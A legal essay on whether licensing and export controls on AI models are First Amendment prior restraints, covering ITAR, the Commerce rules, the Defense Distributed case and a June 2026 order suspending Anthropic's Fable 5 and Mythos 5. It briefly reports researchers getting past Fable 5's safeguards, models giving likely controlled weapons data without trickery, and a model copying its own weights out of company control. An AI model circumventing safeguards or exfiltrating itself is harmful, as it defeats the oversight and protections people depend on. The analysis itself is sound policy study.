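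The labels "classic" and "administrative" mostly describe the form of the control, which seems the wrong thing to focus on. A licensing agency that turns a developer down has forbidden the release just as a judge would. The distrust of prior restraint began with the licensing of printers, and in *Near* the Court remarked that the protection does not rest "on mere procedural details". Modern park permit systems are acceptable mainly because the official has no interest in the message. An AI license would deserve the same leniency only if the same were true of the officials who granted it.

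The proposal also conflicts with itself over who bears the burden of proof. Mark and Scher use the Food and Drug Administration as one of their models and say that companies should have to demonstrate a product's safety before they may market it. Yet one of their safeguards requires the government to justify a refusal. Perhaps the developer could supply the test results, and the agency would then have to convince a judge that they justified refusing permission. This would work well enough when a model clearly failed, but not when the tests were inconclusive, which may be the most common case. A drug with inconclusive trials stays off the market, whereas *Freedman* allows a film to be shown if the censor cannot prove its case.

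### A paper, a set of weights and a hosted model

Suppose a university group discovers a way to train frontier models with half the computing power, and Congress has authorized an agency to keep such methods secret. The agency could do this in several ways, which Mark and Scher do not distinguish when they use the term "classic prior restraint." A law that only punished the researchers after they published would not strictly be a prior restraint, but it would still be content-based and would have to survive strict scrutiny.

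If the agency asked a judge to block the paper, it would have to meet Stewart's test. The damage might well be irreparable, because nobody can make readers forget a method. But it would be neither certain nor immediate, because somebody would first have to copy the method, assemble the computers, train a model, and then misuse it or lose control of it. A judge who reasoned as Warren did might block the paper anyway, because it would save other developers from trying some approaches that fail. Still, Warren's remark that the public could debate nuclear policy without the technical details would be less convincing here, because a training paper is written for other researchers, who want to discuss the details.

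Finally, the agency could make researchers submit every paper on training for approval. This would be a license in form, but it would also be very close to the old English system of press licensing, and a short deadline for decisions would not fix that. Mark and Scher are probably right that restrictions on research papers would fail, but they would fail because the government would be objecting to what the papers say, and it would not matter much whether it did so through a judge or a licensing office.

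A license to post weights is a closer case. If the First Amendment does not cover weights, the prior-restraint cases would help the developer only to the extent that the license restricted someone's speech in another way. If it does cover them, the developer would compare the license to the one for news racks in *Lakewood*, because running a language model's weights nearly always produces language, and the government would compare weights to the lock-breaking tools in *Green*. A license for every powerful model, including those that control robots or predict protein shapes, would be less closely tied to expression than one for chatbots alone, so the broader law might be harder to challenge as a whole.

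The wording of the standard would matter at least as much. Mark and Scher write that developers should release frontier models only when the government can assure the public that they are "aligned and safe". As a legal standard, that wording would give an official nearly as much freedom as the mayor had in *Lakewood*, since people disagree about which values a model should be aligned with. A rule that refused a license only if the model broke into a specified test network would be much safer legally. Even then, *Thomas* is an imperfect precedent, because a park official who turns down a rally can often offer another day, but a developer who may not release a model's weights cannot usefully release them somewhere else.

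A deadline for reviewing weights also creates a problem that a deadline for reviewing films did not. If the developer may publish once the agency runs out of time, any mistaken release is permanent. But if silence counts as a refusal, the agency can block publication by doing nothing, which *Freedman* forbids. *Freedman* required the censor to go to court and ask for a brief order that keeps things as they are. That seems workable for weights, and the case for such an order is unusually good, because a few weeks' delay does most developers little harm and nobody can recall a published file. The process would be harder on a university lab with a small model, which might drop the release rather than hire a lawyer, much as a theater owner might give up on a single film.

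Mark and Scher put access to hosted models in the same class as the release of weights. In some ways, requiring a license to sell access looks even easier to defend, since it resembles an ordinary business license. In *FW/PBS v. City of Dallas* (1990), a case about sexually oriented businesses, three justices would not have required the city to go to court and carry the burden of proof. They reasoned partly that a company that depends entirely on a license has every incentive to sue for it, which is largely true of an AI company too.

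But a hosted chatbot also delivers text to readers, so its connection to expression is at least as close as a news rack's. And the government has less need to approve it in advance, because the provider can switch it off. A law could let a company launch after giving notice, and let the agency ask a judge to suspend the model once there was evidence against it. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government would have to explain why that would not be enough. It probably could not do so for most models, but it might for one that could do great damage within hours or copy its own weights to a computer outside the company's control.

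A power to suspend a license would need limits too. If the agency took a chatbot offline because of what it told users last month, the order would also block everything it might tell them next month. Minnesota did the same to Near when it forbade future issues of his newspaper because nine past issues were objectionable. A suspension order would be much easier to defend if it were based on a failed break-in test and ended once the developer fixed the fault.

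## How do arms and export rules treat technical information?

The United States has long required licenses to export some kinds of information. The State Department licenses exports of weapons and the knowledge needed to make them, and the Commerce Department licenses exports of goods and knowledge that have both civilian and military uses. Bernstein and Junger challenged these rules over encryption programs, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic relied on the Commerce Department's version. The rules raise few speech problems when a company ships missile parts to a foreign buyer, but many more when a person exports only an explanation.

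### What the arms rules cover

The State Department's rules are the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which carry out the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. Davis (2016), in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State*, described them in the Fifth Circuit's ruling on the federal gun-file dispute, and Judge Edith Jones's dissent from that ruling gives more detail. As the rules stood then, they worked roughly like this:

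1. The State Department keeps a Munitions List, which describes kinds of weapons by their attributes instead of naming every product.
2. *Technical data* is information that somebody needs to design, make, operate, repair or modify anything on the list. Blueprints, photographs and instructions all count, even if the government has never classified them.
3. Anyone who wants to export technical data needs a license or other written approval. "Export" included "oral or visual disclosure" to a foreign person, in the United States or abroad.
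4. People who are unsure whether the rules apply can ask for a ruling, which has a 45-day target. Officials can then refuse a license on grounds of world peace or national security, or whenever refusal is "otherwise advisable".

Arms and export rules treat disclosing technical information to a foreigner as an export, even if the conversation takes place in the United States and the person never leaves. A foreign engineer who studies a missile drawing in Ohio could fly home with what he learned, and customs officers would have no way to detect it. A deliberate violation can bring a fine of more than a million dollars and up to twenty years in prison.

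The rules exclude general scientific and engineering principles that schools commonly teach. They also exclude information in the "public domain", which here means published information that people can generally get through channels such as bookstores, libraries and open conferences. The term also covers university research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. This meaning is unrelated to copyright.

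The State Department has argued that this protection for publishing covers only information that is already public, though it sounds broader. On this reading, a magazine may reprint a gun design from a library book, but an inventor needs approval before publishing a new one. Jones objected that this would let officials suppress discussion of any innovation in firearms, since nothing new is in the public domain yet.

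### The government's own lawyers object

In May 1978, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, examined whether researchers could be required to get a license to disclose encryption ideas they had developed without government support. Its opinion, *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*, concluded that this requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint because the licensing system lacked meaningful safeguards. The office thought the government might fix this by adopting precise standards and a requirement that it go promptly to court whenever it blocked a disclosure. *Freedman* had imposed similar requirements on film censors.

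The Ninth Circuit dealt with a very different kind of disclosure that year in *United States v. Edler Industries*. Edler, an American aerospace company, had agreed to give a French firm technical help with a tape-wrapping program. The State Department refused to license the export, but the company sent the information anyway. The trial court fined the company $25,000 and gave Vernon Edler a suspended two-year sentence, on condition that he spend ten weekends in custody.

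The court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had read the rules too broadly. The court limited the rules to data "significantly and directly related" to specific items on the Munitions List. If the information also had peaceful uses, the government would have to show that the exporter knew, or had reason to know, that the recipient intended the prohibited use. The court reasoned that, under this reading, the rules controlled the conduct of helping a foreign enterprise get military equipment and did not interfere with protected speech.

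The State Department later asked for advice on a proposed revision of the rules. The Justice Department's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981), dated July 1, used *Edler* to sort disclosures by the speaker's relationship to the foreign user:

- **Helping a foreign firm under an agreement.** The government can require a license, because the information is part of a larger transaction. Telling an accomplice how to get into a bank is likewise part of a robbery.
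- **Promoting a sale.** The government can probably require a license here too, since courts protect advertising less than other speech.
- **Speaking with no connection to a foreign enterprise.** The government generally cannot require a license merely because the speaker has reason to know that a listener might take the information abroad and use it to make weapons.

The department's examples of unconnected speakers were a university lecturer and an engineer discussing theory at home with foreign friends. It would have allowed a restraint on such people only in special circumstances, such as a grave and immediate threat to national security. It also admitted that the robbery comparison was imperfect, because a bank robber breaks American law, while a French company that makes rocket parts in France does not. The department answered that the government could regulate the Americans who joined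 in because it had no other way to control the danger. This argument is convincing for a company with a contract, but would be much less so for an engineer who answers a stranger's question.

Later that month, the Justice Department objected even more strongly to draft Commerce Department rules that would have exempted "basic" research but required a license to share the results of "applied" research with foreign nationals. Its *Constitutionality of Proposed Revisions of the Export Administration Regulations* (1981) gave the example of a professor who would need permission to teach foreign students something useful for overhauling certain computer chips. The department doubted that any court would uphold this, and thought the distinction between basic and applied research too slight to justify a licensing requirement.

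The department suggested that the government could cover far more conduct by punishing harmful disclosures afterwards, with an optional advice service for people who were unsure. It would have kept licensing for exports very likely to cause grave harm, such as giving an adversary data with direct military uses.

The State Department's revised draft only partly solved the problem. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984) noted a new exemption for a university's full-time foreign employees. Their colleagues would still have needed consent to share the same data with a foreign student, part-time worker or seminar visitor.

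These opinions do not bind any court, but they matter because the government's own lawyers wrote them during the Cold War, when the government had strong reasons to want the power. The lawyers also assumed that technical information is speech, which gave officials a reason to describe a disputed item as something else.

### The book and the disk

Philip Karn wanted to export the same encryption code in a book and on a computer disk. The State Department allowed anyone to export the book, *Applied Cryptography*, but required a license for the disk.

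Karn argued that people could read the disk too. *3D Printed Speech* (Huang, 2022) recounts that he pointed to comments in the code, which a computer ignores and only a human reader can use. He also relied on the Justice Department's opinions. In its letter rejecting his appeal, the State Department replied that it controlled the disk "because it can function to encrypt communications", and not for any information on it. It added that the opinions did not apply because they concerned technical data and the disk held software.

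In 1996, a federal trial court in Washington, D.C., ruled for the government in Karn's case. It assumed that the encryption code was speech but upheld the export rule as content-neutral. The appeals court never decided whether that was right, because President Clinton moved nonmilitary encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which made Karn's appeal moot. Patel, the trial judge in Bernstein's case, had to address the same change.

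The disk saved its user the work of typing in the code, so there was some reason to treat it differently from the book. But the license requirement probably did little for security, because a foreign programmer could buy the book and type in the code. The argument from function is stronger for a large AI model, because nobody will retype billions of weights from a book. A paper explaining how the model works also gives its readers much less than a copy of the weights would.

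### The federal fight over gun files

Defense Distributed began posting gun files in 2012. On May 8, 2013, a few days after the Liberator pistol's release, the State Department wrote that the company might have released technical data without authorization and must remove the files while officials reviewed them. People had already downloaded the Liberator more than 100,000 times, according to Huang. The company took the files down and asked for rulings on whether the arms rules applied. The State Department took nearly two years to answer and refused to exempt most of the files. Meanwhile, copies remained on other sites, including the Pirate Bay.

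Jones wrote that in almost forty years the State Department had never before tried to enforce the arms rules against someone for posting files online. The department's position was also hard to reconcile with the statement of one of its officials, who had told the court in Bernstein's case that the rules did not require anyone to submit general scientific publications for review.

The company sued in 2015 and asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would let it publish while the case continued. The trial judge refused, and in September 2016 the Fifth Circuit upheld the refusal by two votes to one, without deciding whether the company was likely to win.

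Writing for the majority, Davis reasoned that wrongly refusing the injunction would deprive the company of its rights for a time, while wrongly granting it would leave new files online "essentially forever", even if the government later won. The company replied that the files were already available elsewhere, but this did not apply to the many others it planned to release.

The majority's reasoning would favor the government in almost any dispute over digital information, including model weights, because a court can end a delay but cannot undo a release. The licensing rule also helped the government by shifting the burden to the company. In the Pentagon Papers case, officials had to ask a judge to stop the newspapers, and they carried a heavy burden. Here the rule had already stopped the company, so the company had to ask the judge for help.

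Jones would have ruled for the company. She argued that "export" ordinarily means shipping goods to another country, so Congress had not clearly given the State Department power over a free posting on an American website. If disclosure to any foreign person is an export, she added, the public-domain exception makes little sense, because foreigners visit American libraries and read American magazines. The government suggested that the company could have checked the citizenship of anyone who downloaded its files. Jones called this ludicrous, since people can easily lie about their identity online.

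On the First Amendment, she considered the rule content-based because the State Department had no interest in design files for jewelry or kitchen supplies. She accepted that the government's interest was compelling but thought the rule restricted far too much speech. Under the government's theory, for example, the technology news site CNET might have needed a license to publish a document, as it had done, on the performance requirements for government surveillance drones. She also found that the rule was a prior restraint with almost none of the *Freedman* safeguards. The deadlines were loose, officials had wide discretion, and Congress had barred courts from reviewing which items belonged on the Munitions List.

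The majority had a fair answer to part of this, since nobody disputed that Americans could share the files with each other, and the government objected only to posting them where anyone in the world could download them. But there was no reliable way to publish online only to Americans. Anthropic had a similar problem in June 2026, when it could not separate its users by citizenship.

In March 2017, the full Fifth Circuit voted nine to five against rehearing *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (Davis and Elrod, 2017). Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod, joined by three colleagues, objected in dissent that ten other circuits require judges to consider who is likely to win before they deny an injunction in a speech case, and that the "temporary" harm had already lasted more than three years. These objections are serious, because a court that does not ask whether a restraint is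 lawful has no good way to judge how much harm it does.

The majority was open about what it had left undecided:

- whether the First Amendment protects the files;
- which level of scrutiny applies;
- whether posting a file for anyone to download is an export;
- whether the arms rules are an unlawful prior restraint.

The parties settled before any court gave a final answer. In January 2018, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. That July, the State Department, by then under the Trump administration, abruptly agreed to let the company publish. Huang reports that twenty-one state attorneys general sued to block the settlement and a judge temporarily stopped the release.

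As part of the settlement, the State Department had begun moving control of such files to the Commerce Department. The move took effect for most firearms in March 2020, but an injunction kept the files under the State Department. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit lifted that injunction, holding that Congress had barred courts from reviewing changes to the Munitions List. By then, six years after the company sued, no court had finally ruled on whether the 2013 demand violated the First Amendment.

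Huang writes that the transfer freed the Liberator for export, because the Commerce Department does not require approval before publication. Most information needs no approval, but section 734.7 of the Commerce rules still requires a license to post a file online if a 3D printer or similar machine can use it directly to make a gun or a gun's frame or receiver.

### The Commerce Department's rules

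The Export Administration Regulations cover "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military uses, such as advanced chips. In these rules, "technology" means the information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so it plays much the same role as technical data in the arms rules.

The Commerce Department restricts publishing much less. Apart from exceptions such as the one for gun files, its rules do not apply to published technology or software, meaning material available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting something on a public website counts as publishing it, and a scientist can also send a manuscript to foreign editors to get it published. This removes many of the prior-restraint problems that the Justice Department identified in 1981, since a professor who posts a new result publicly does not need permission first.

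Unlike published technology, unpublished technology can be subject to export rules even when it stays in the United States. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country is a *deemed export*, which the rules treat as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Lawful permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign persons. The rule also leaves out object code. According to the Commerce Department, as reported in the Harvard Law Review, letting someone briefly see an item is not necessarily a release.

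An American laboratory with an unpublished design for a controlled chip may need a license to show it to a Chinese engineer at the next desk, but it can usually post the same design on its public website without one. This makes more sense as a compromise than as a rule meant only to keep information from China. The government controls what companies choose to keep secret and mostly leaves open publication alone. The compromise still restricts private scientific discussion. The lecturer and the engineer at home with friends, whom the Justice Department worried about in 1981, might still need a license to discuss controlled technology that nobody had published.

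People also have fewer ways to challenge the Commerce Department's export decisions than those of most other agencies. The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires agencies to invite public comment on proposed rules, and it lets people sue over decisions that are arbitrary or unsupported by the evidence. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorizes the Commerce rules, exempts nearly everything officials do under it from these provisions, except for some penalty procedures.

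The 2018 statute does not expressly bar constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court said Congress must be very clear if it wants to keep such claims out of court. Jones argued for a similarly narrow reading of the limits in the arms statute. A company can probably also argue that the Commerce Department did something the statute plainly does not allow, though courts rarely accept that argument. It cannot make the ordinary complaint that officials reasoned badly or ignored the evidence.

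The 2018 statute makes it harder for anyone to take the government to court. The First Amendment therefore matters more in export cases than it otherwise would, because it is one of the few remaining ways to get a judge to examine the decision. That barrier to court review also makes the system harder to defend under *Freedman*.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

In the last week of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department applied these rules to model weights for the first time. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, published in the Federal Register on January 15, 2025, created a control category for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The rule also limited exports of advanced chips.

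The framework did not control model weights that the developer had published. The Commerce Department said that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights without a license "currently outweigh the risks". It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, reasoning that an adversary would not steal a model worse than one it could download. More closed models would therefore have become exempt as open-weight models improved.

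The rule raised fewer free-speech problems than a general license requirement for weights would have. A company that sends secret weights to a foreign data center is not trying to address the public, and its position is closer to Edler's than to the lecturer's. The stricter treatment of closed models also matched the existing distinction between unpublished and published technology.

But the Commerce Department had given a practical reason for sparing open-weight models, and by saying "currently" it left itself free to change the policy. The exclusion for published material is a regulation that the department can amend, as the exception for gun files shows. The 2018 statute has no equivalent of the Berman Amendment, which stops the president from using emergency sanctions powers to control "informational materials", according to the Harvard Law Review. If the department wrote a similar exception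 for powerful weights, a developer would need permission before posting them. That would revive the questions that the Fifth Circuit left open in 2016, and the stakes would be far higher than in that case, which involved files for a plastic pistol.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the framework, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. According to Harvard Law Review, the administration said the rule had "stifled American innovation". The rescission left the Commerce Department without a category written for model weights when it acted against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a year later.

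### Can an answer from a model be a controlled export?

A foreign user can get help from a model without having its weights. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that some of the answers models give are already subject to export controls. Arms and export rules both define controlled information by what it helps people do, regardless of who or what produced it. A working design for a missile guidance system would be technical data if an engineer drew it, so the same design from a chatbot should be too.

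For their article, researchers at the Law Reform Institute tested publicly available models from four leading American developers. They worked with an expert who had handled such rulings for the State Department, and asked the models for information about several kinds of weapon on the Munitions List. Every model gave an answer that would probably count as technical data in at least one category, and the researchers did not have to trick any of them. The researchers did not build anything to check the answers, so the experiment shows more about how broad the legal definition is than about how much the answers would help an enemy.

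According to the article, the best candidate for the exporter is the company that runs the model and decides who may use it, since a user in China is the recipient. Civil penalties do not require proof of intent, so a company could be liable even if a user tricked the model into answering. The company would also often need to know each user's nationality and location, and users can lie about both.

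The exclusions for public information would protect many of a model's answers, since models learn largely from public text. But the article argues that some answers would not be protected. A model may combine scattered facts into something no source contains, or work out a detail that nobody has published. The arms rules also recognize only certain channels of publication. And a private answer to one person is not a publication, even if anyone can open an account and ask.

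The point about new details is the strongest of these, because if a model invents a better radar component, the design has not been published anywhere. The argument is weaker when a model only gathers published facts, as a reference librarian does. Extending it to that case would let officials control a summary of books that anyone may export.

The article does not analyze the First Amendment, but the Justice Department's 1981 opinions suggest that it limits how far these rules can reach. A company that signs a contract to help a foreign arms maker with its designs is much like Edler, whether its engineers or its model do the work. A provider that answers questions from millions of strangers has no such contract with most of them and is closer to the university lecturer. Charging for a subscription would not change this, because the Justice Department rejected the idea that a fee turns technical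 data into the less protected category of commercial speech. *Edler* would also make it hard to convict a provider over an answer with peaceful uses if the provider had no reason to suspect a military use.

The comparison with a lecturer works only if a model's answer is somebody's speech, which Salib denies. But even if no one is speaking, a filter that blocked everything the export rules might cover would keep American readers from lawful answers on aerospace, advanced manufacturing and many other subjects. The Just Security article itself warns that blanket restrictions would damage research and education, and proposes focusing them on the most sensitive subjects.

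The argument also applies more easily to a particular answer than to a whole model. Harvard Law Review notes that the Commerce Department has said mere "potential access" to technology is not a release, so a chatbot that could produce a guidance design has not released one until it does. An agency relying on this argument would have good reason to make the provider block such designs, but much less reason to stop people from asking the model about anything else.

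## Was the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models a prior restraint?

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that both used the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave a version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, only to partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity program. Both were offline by Friday night, June 12, because of the order. No court ever ruled on the order, so any answer about whether it was a prior restraint has to rely on the government's letters, the export rules and older speech cases.

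### From June 9 to June 30

A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the June 9 release several times and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). On Thursday evening, Amazon called the administration about a report by its researchers, who had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. The source said the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details.

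Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's "is informed" letter arrived more than four hours later, at 5:21 p.m. Some accounts, including HSF Kramer's, describe the 90 minutes as the deadline for complying with the letter. Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone and kept its other models available.

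On June 26, Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again and extended that access to their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed restricted until June 30, when the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards for current and future releases. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the department reserved the right to restore the license requirement.

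### Two accounts of the danger

The White House adviser David Sacks gave the administration's account that weekend. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), he said a trusted partner of both the administration and Anthropic had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and he described the result as a working cyber weapon. He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused.

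In his letter, Lutnick instead stressed the fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* ties the order to concerns about access to Mythos in particular, though it was unclear which organization had gained access or how.

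These two worries require different remedies. A way around Fable 5's safeguards works as well for an American criminal as for a Chinese spy, so barring foreigners is an odd response. Chinese access to Mythos would better explain why the order was based on nationality and why it covered a model the public couldn't use anyway.

Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had seen only a narrow technique that exposed a few minor, already known software flaws. After two more weeks of testing, Anthropic reported that much weaker models could find the same flaws. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion to the report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the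 government to lift the restrictions.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). Outsiders have had to rely mostly on Anthropic's tests, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own product.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers Lutnick relied on. The first, in the 2018 export statute, lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a department regulation, lets it require a license when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports about the models' hacking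 abilities gave some factual basis for concern about such users. But Lutnick applied the regulation to foreigners everywhere, which the firm calls unprecedented. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that earlier is-informed letters typically dealt with sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to specific buyers.

The main doubt is whether a person who types a question into a hosted model has received an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal theory plausible but distinguishes three things the department might be controlling:

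- **The weights.** These are the best fit for the rules on technology, but they never leave Anthropic's servers. A control on them would reach the company's foreign employees and hardly any customers.
- **Particular answers.** Some might contain information that a person needs to develop or use a controlled item. But Lutnick restricted the whole of both models, not a category of answers.
- **Access to the running model.** This is what the order actually stopped, and it has the weakest support in the rules.

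According to Mayer Brown, the department issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls, and the opinions are still on its website. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to remote access. That suggests the House thought the department lacked the power to control remote access, though legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

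The government's best reply is *distillation*, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. If a rival can copy much of a model that way, giving it access starts to resemble transferring the model. Harvard Law Review answers that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though people can reverse-engineer it with effort. This answer is good for foreign users inside the United States but weaker for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country can still be an export. Even so, an export requires something to leave the country, and only the model's answers leave Anthropic's servers.

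Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic might have relied on the exclusion for published software. That argument seems weak, since nobody outside the company received a copy of the model. But to oppose it, the government would have had to argue, awkwardly, that opening a model to the public releases its technology to foreigners without publishing it.

Four House members, two from each party, also questioned the order's procedure. In a June 18 letter to Lutnick, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), they asked whether his department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 statute requires before it identifies an emerging technology. Kessler told the House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, because is-informed letters don't need the sign-offs that license applications do. He may be right about such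 letters in general, but Lutnick had also invoked the emerging-technology section, which the House members had asked about.

### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, so the challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Its developers include Canadians working from Canada (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). On June 23 it sued in federal court in Washington, D.C., asking a judge to cancel the order. The company said it had lost the tool at the center of its development work and could never catch up in such a fast-moving field.

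Legion claimed that the order exceeded the 2018 export statute and the president's emergency economic powers and violated the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The last claim was harder to win because the 2018 statute is exempt from most of that act. The claim that Lutnick had exceeded his authority had better prospects, though the government might have argued that courts had no power to hear it. It had argued this in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020), an earlier challenge to the export rules. FedEx lost, but on appeal the D.C. Circuit did consider whether the department had exceeded the statute.

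Legion also argued that the order restricted "informational materials", the books, films and similar works that the Berman Amendment shields from emergency sanctions. A model's answer to a question about contract law resembles a book on the subject. But Lutnick invoked the export statute, which has no such limit, so Legion would have had to persuade the judge to apply a limit on a power that Lutnick hadn't cited. The comparison is more useful to the First Amendment argument, because in passing the Berman Amendment Congress recognized that a trade restriction can become a restriction on ideas.

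Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. No court decided whether hosted access is an export, whether Lutnick had the authority he claimed, whether the order restricted anyone's protected speech, or whether it was a prior restraint.

If the department sends another letter like this one, a judge will probably start with the export question, since courts avoid constitutional rulings when a statute settles the case. The judge could then set aside the order without deciding what the First Amendment requires.

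### Did the order restrain speech?

Anthropic had no plans to publish its models' weights, so a speech claim against the order has to rest mainly on the models' answers. Users have the best claim. They lost Fable 5's answers on every subject, though the government objected only to its help with hacking. If *Lamont* gives Americans a right to receive foreign propaganda by mail, they presumably have some interest in receiving a chatbot's explanation of a tax law. Anthropic could add a weaker claim based on its editorial choices.

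The government would reply that the order was a product recall. It could cite *Green*, the lock-breaking case, because the export rules as a whole cover machine tools and chemicals as well as software and have no close connection to expression. But Lutnick's letter covered only two language models, and nearly everything people did with them produced language. That makes the order much more like a restriction on newspaper racks, although the comparison fails for customers who ran the models as agents and never read the output.

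A court would also ask whether the order was content-based. One standard definition of prior restraint, from a New York decision reproduced on Leagle, covers only restrictions imposed "on the basis of the speech's content". Sacks and Lutnick both objected to what the models could help people do. Lutnick later made this slightly less clear by writing on X that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, as Fortune (2026) reports. He probably meant the model's security, but if he meant its opinions, the order would be almost impossible to defend.

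The condition for Fable 5's return had more to do with content than the order did. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it admits that the filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. A programmer whose harmless question is refused loses a lawful answer because of its subject.

### Three days in public

The Pentagon Papers case is a good reply if the government argues that its order stopped nothing in advance because people had already been using Fable 5 for three days. *The New York Times* had printed three installments when a judge ordered it to stop, and the government's suit was about the installments still to come, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. Lutnick's order likewise left alone the answers Fable 5 had given by Friday evening and blocked those it would have given on Saturday. A model writes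 each answer when somebody asks for it, so an order to turn it off always prevents some text from being written.

The government has a better precedent in *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986). A county closed an adult bookstore because of prostitution on the premises, and the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not apply, even though the closure also stopped the sale of books. The prostitution had nothing to do with what the books said. If Fable 5 had been breaking into computers by itself, shutting it down would look much like closing the bookstore. But Amazon's report was about the model's answers, so the government was acting because of the content of those answers, as if the county had closed the store because of its books.

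### "Until further notice"

Lutnick told Anthropic how to apply for a license but not how to qualify for one. Bloomberg's account of his letter mentions application procedures and a requirement that would last "until further notice", but no test that the models had to pass. Rozenshtein calls the letter "standardless". The House members asked what criteria the department would use to restore access, when it would do so, and who would decide.

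An unnamed official gave the nearest thing to a standard after the order, telling Axios that other companies' models did not reach Mythos's level and that any model that did would have to go through the administration. Frazier objected to this kind of selectivity in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (2026), arguing that if advanced hacking skills were the reason, other labs should have received letters too. The official's answer is fair if no other model matched Mythos. But developers can't tell from it what that level is, and Trump's own executive order of June 2 had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models.

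The letter's license requirement could also mean a long wait. The department's general rules give it 90 days to resolve a license application or refer it to the president, and the Supreme Court struck down Chicago's film ordinance over a shorter delay. *Freedman* requires a film censor to go to court if it refuses a license, but the department did not have to. Anthropic had to ask for permission, and because of the exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act, it could not challenge a refusal in the ordinary way.

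The order would need clear standards even if it were content-neutral, as *Thomas* held for park permit systems. In his June 26 letter, Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved organizations "at any time". A court would probably strike down a park permit system that gave an official that much discretion.

If the First Amendment covers people's access to a model's answers, the June order was a prior restraint with almost none of the usual safeguards. Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* quotes critics who called it a prior restraint within days. They were right about the order's form, but their claim also requires that the First Amendment cover this access, and no court has held that it does.

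### An order addressed to foreigners

On its face, the order took nothing from Americans. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), usually called *AOSI*, the Supreme Court considered a law that required groups receiving American money for fighting HIV abroad to adopt a policy against prostitution. The Court had exempted American groups from this requirement in 2013, but it refused to exempt their foreign affiliates because foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Under that ruling, a foreign student using Fable 5 in Paris would have no claim.

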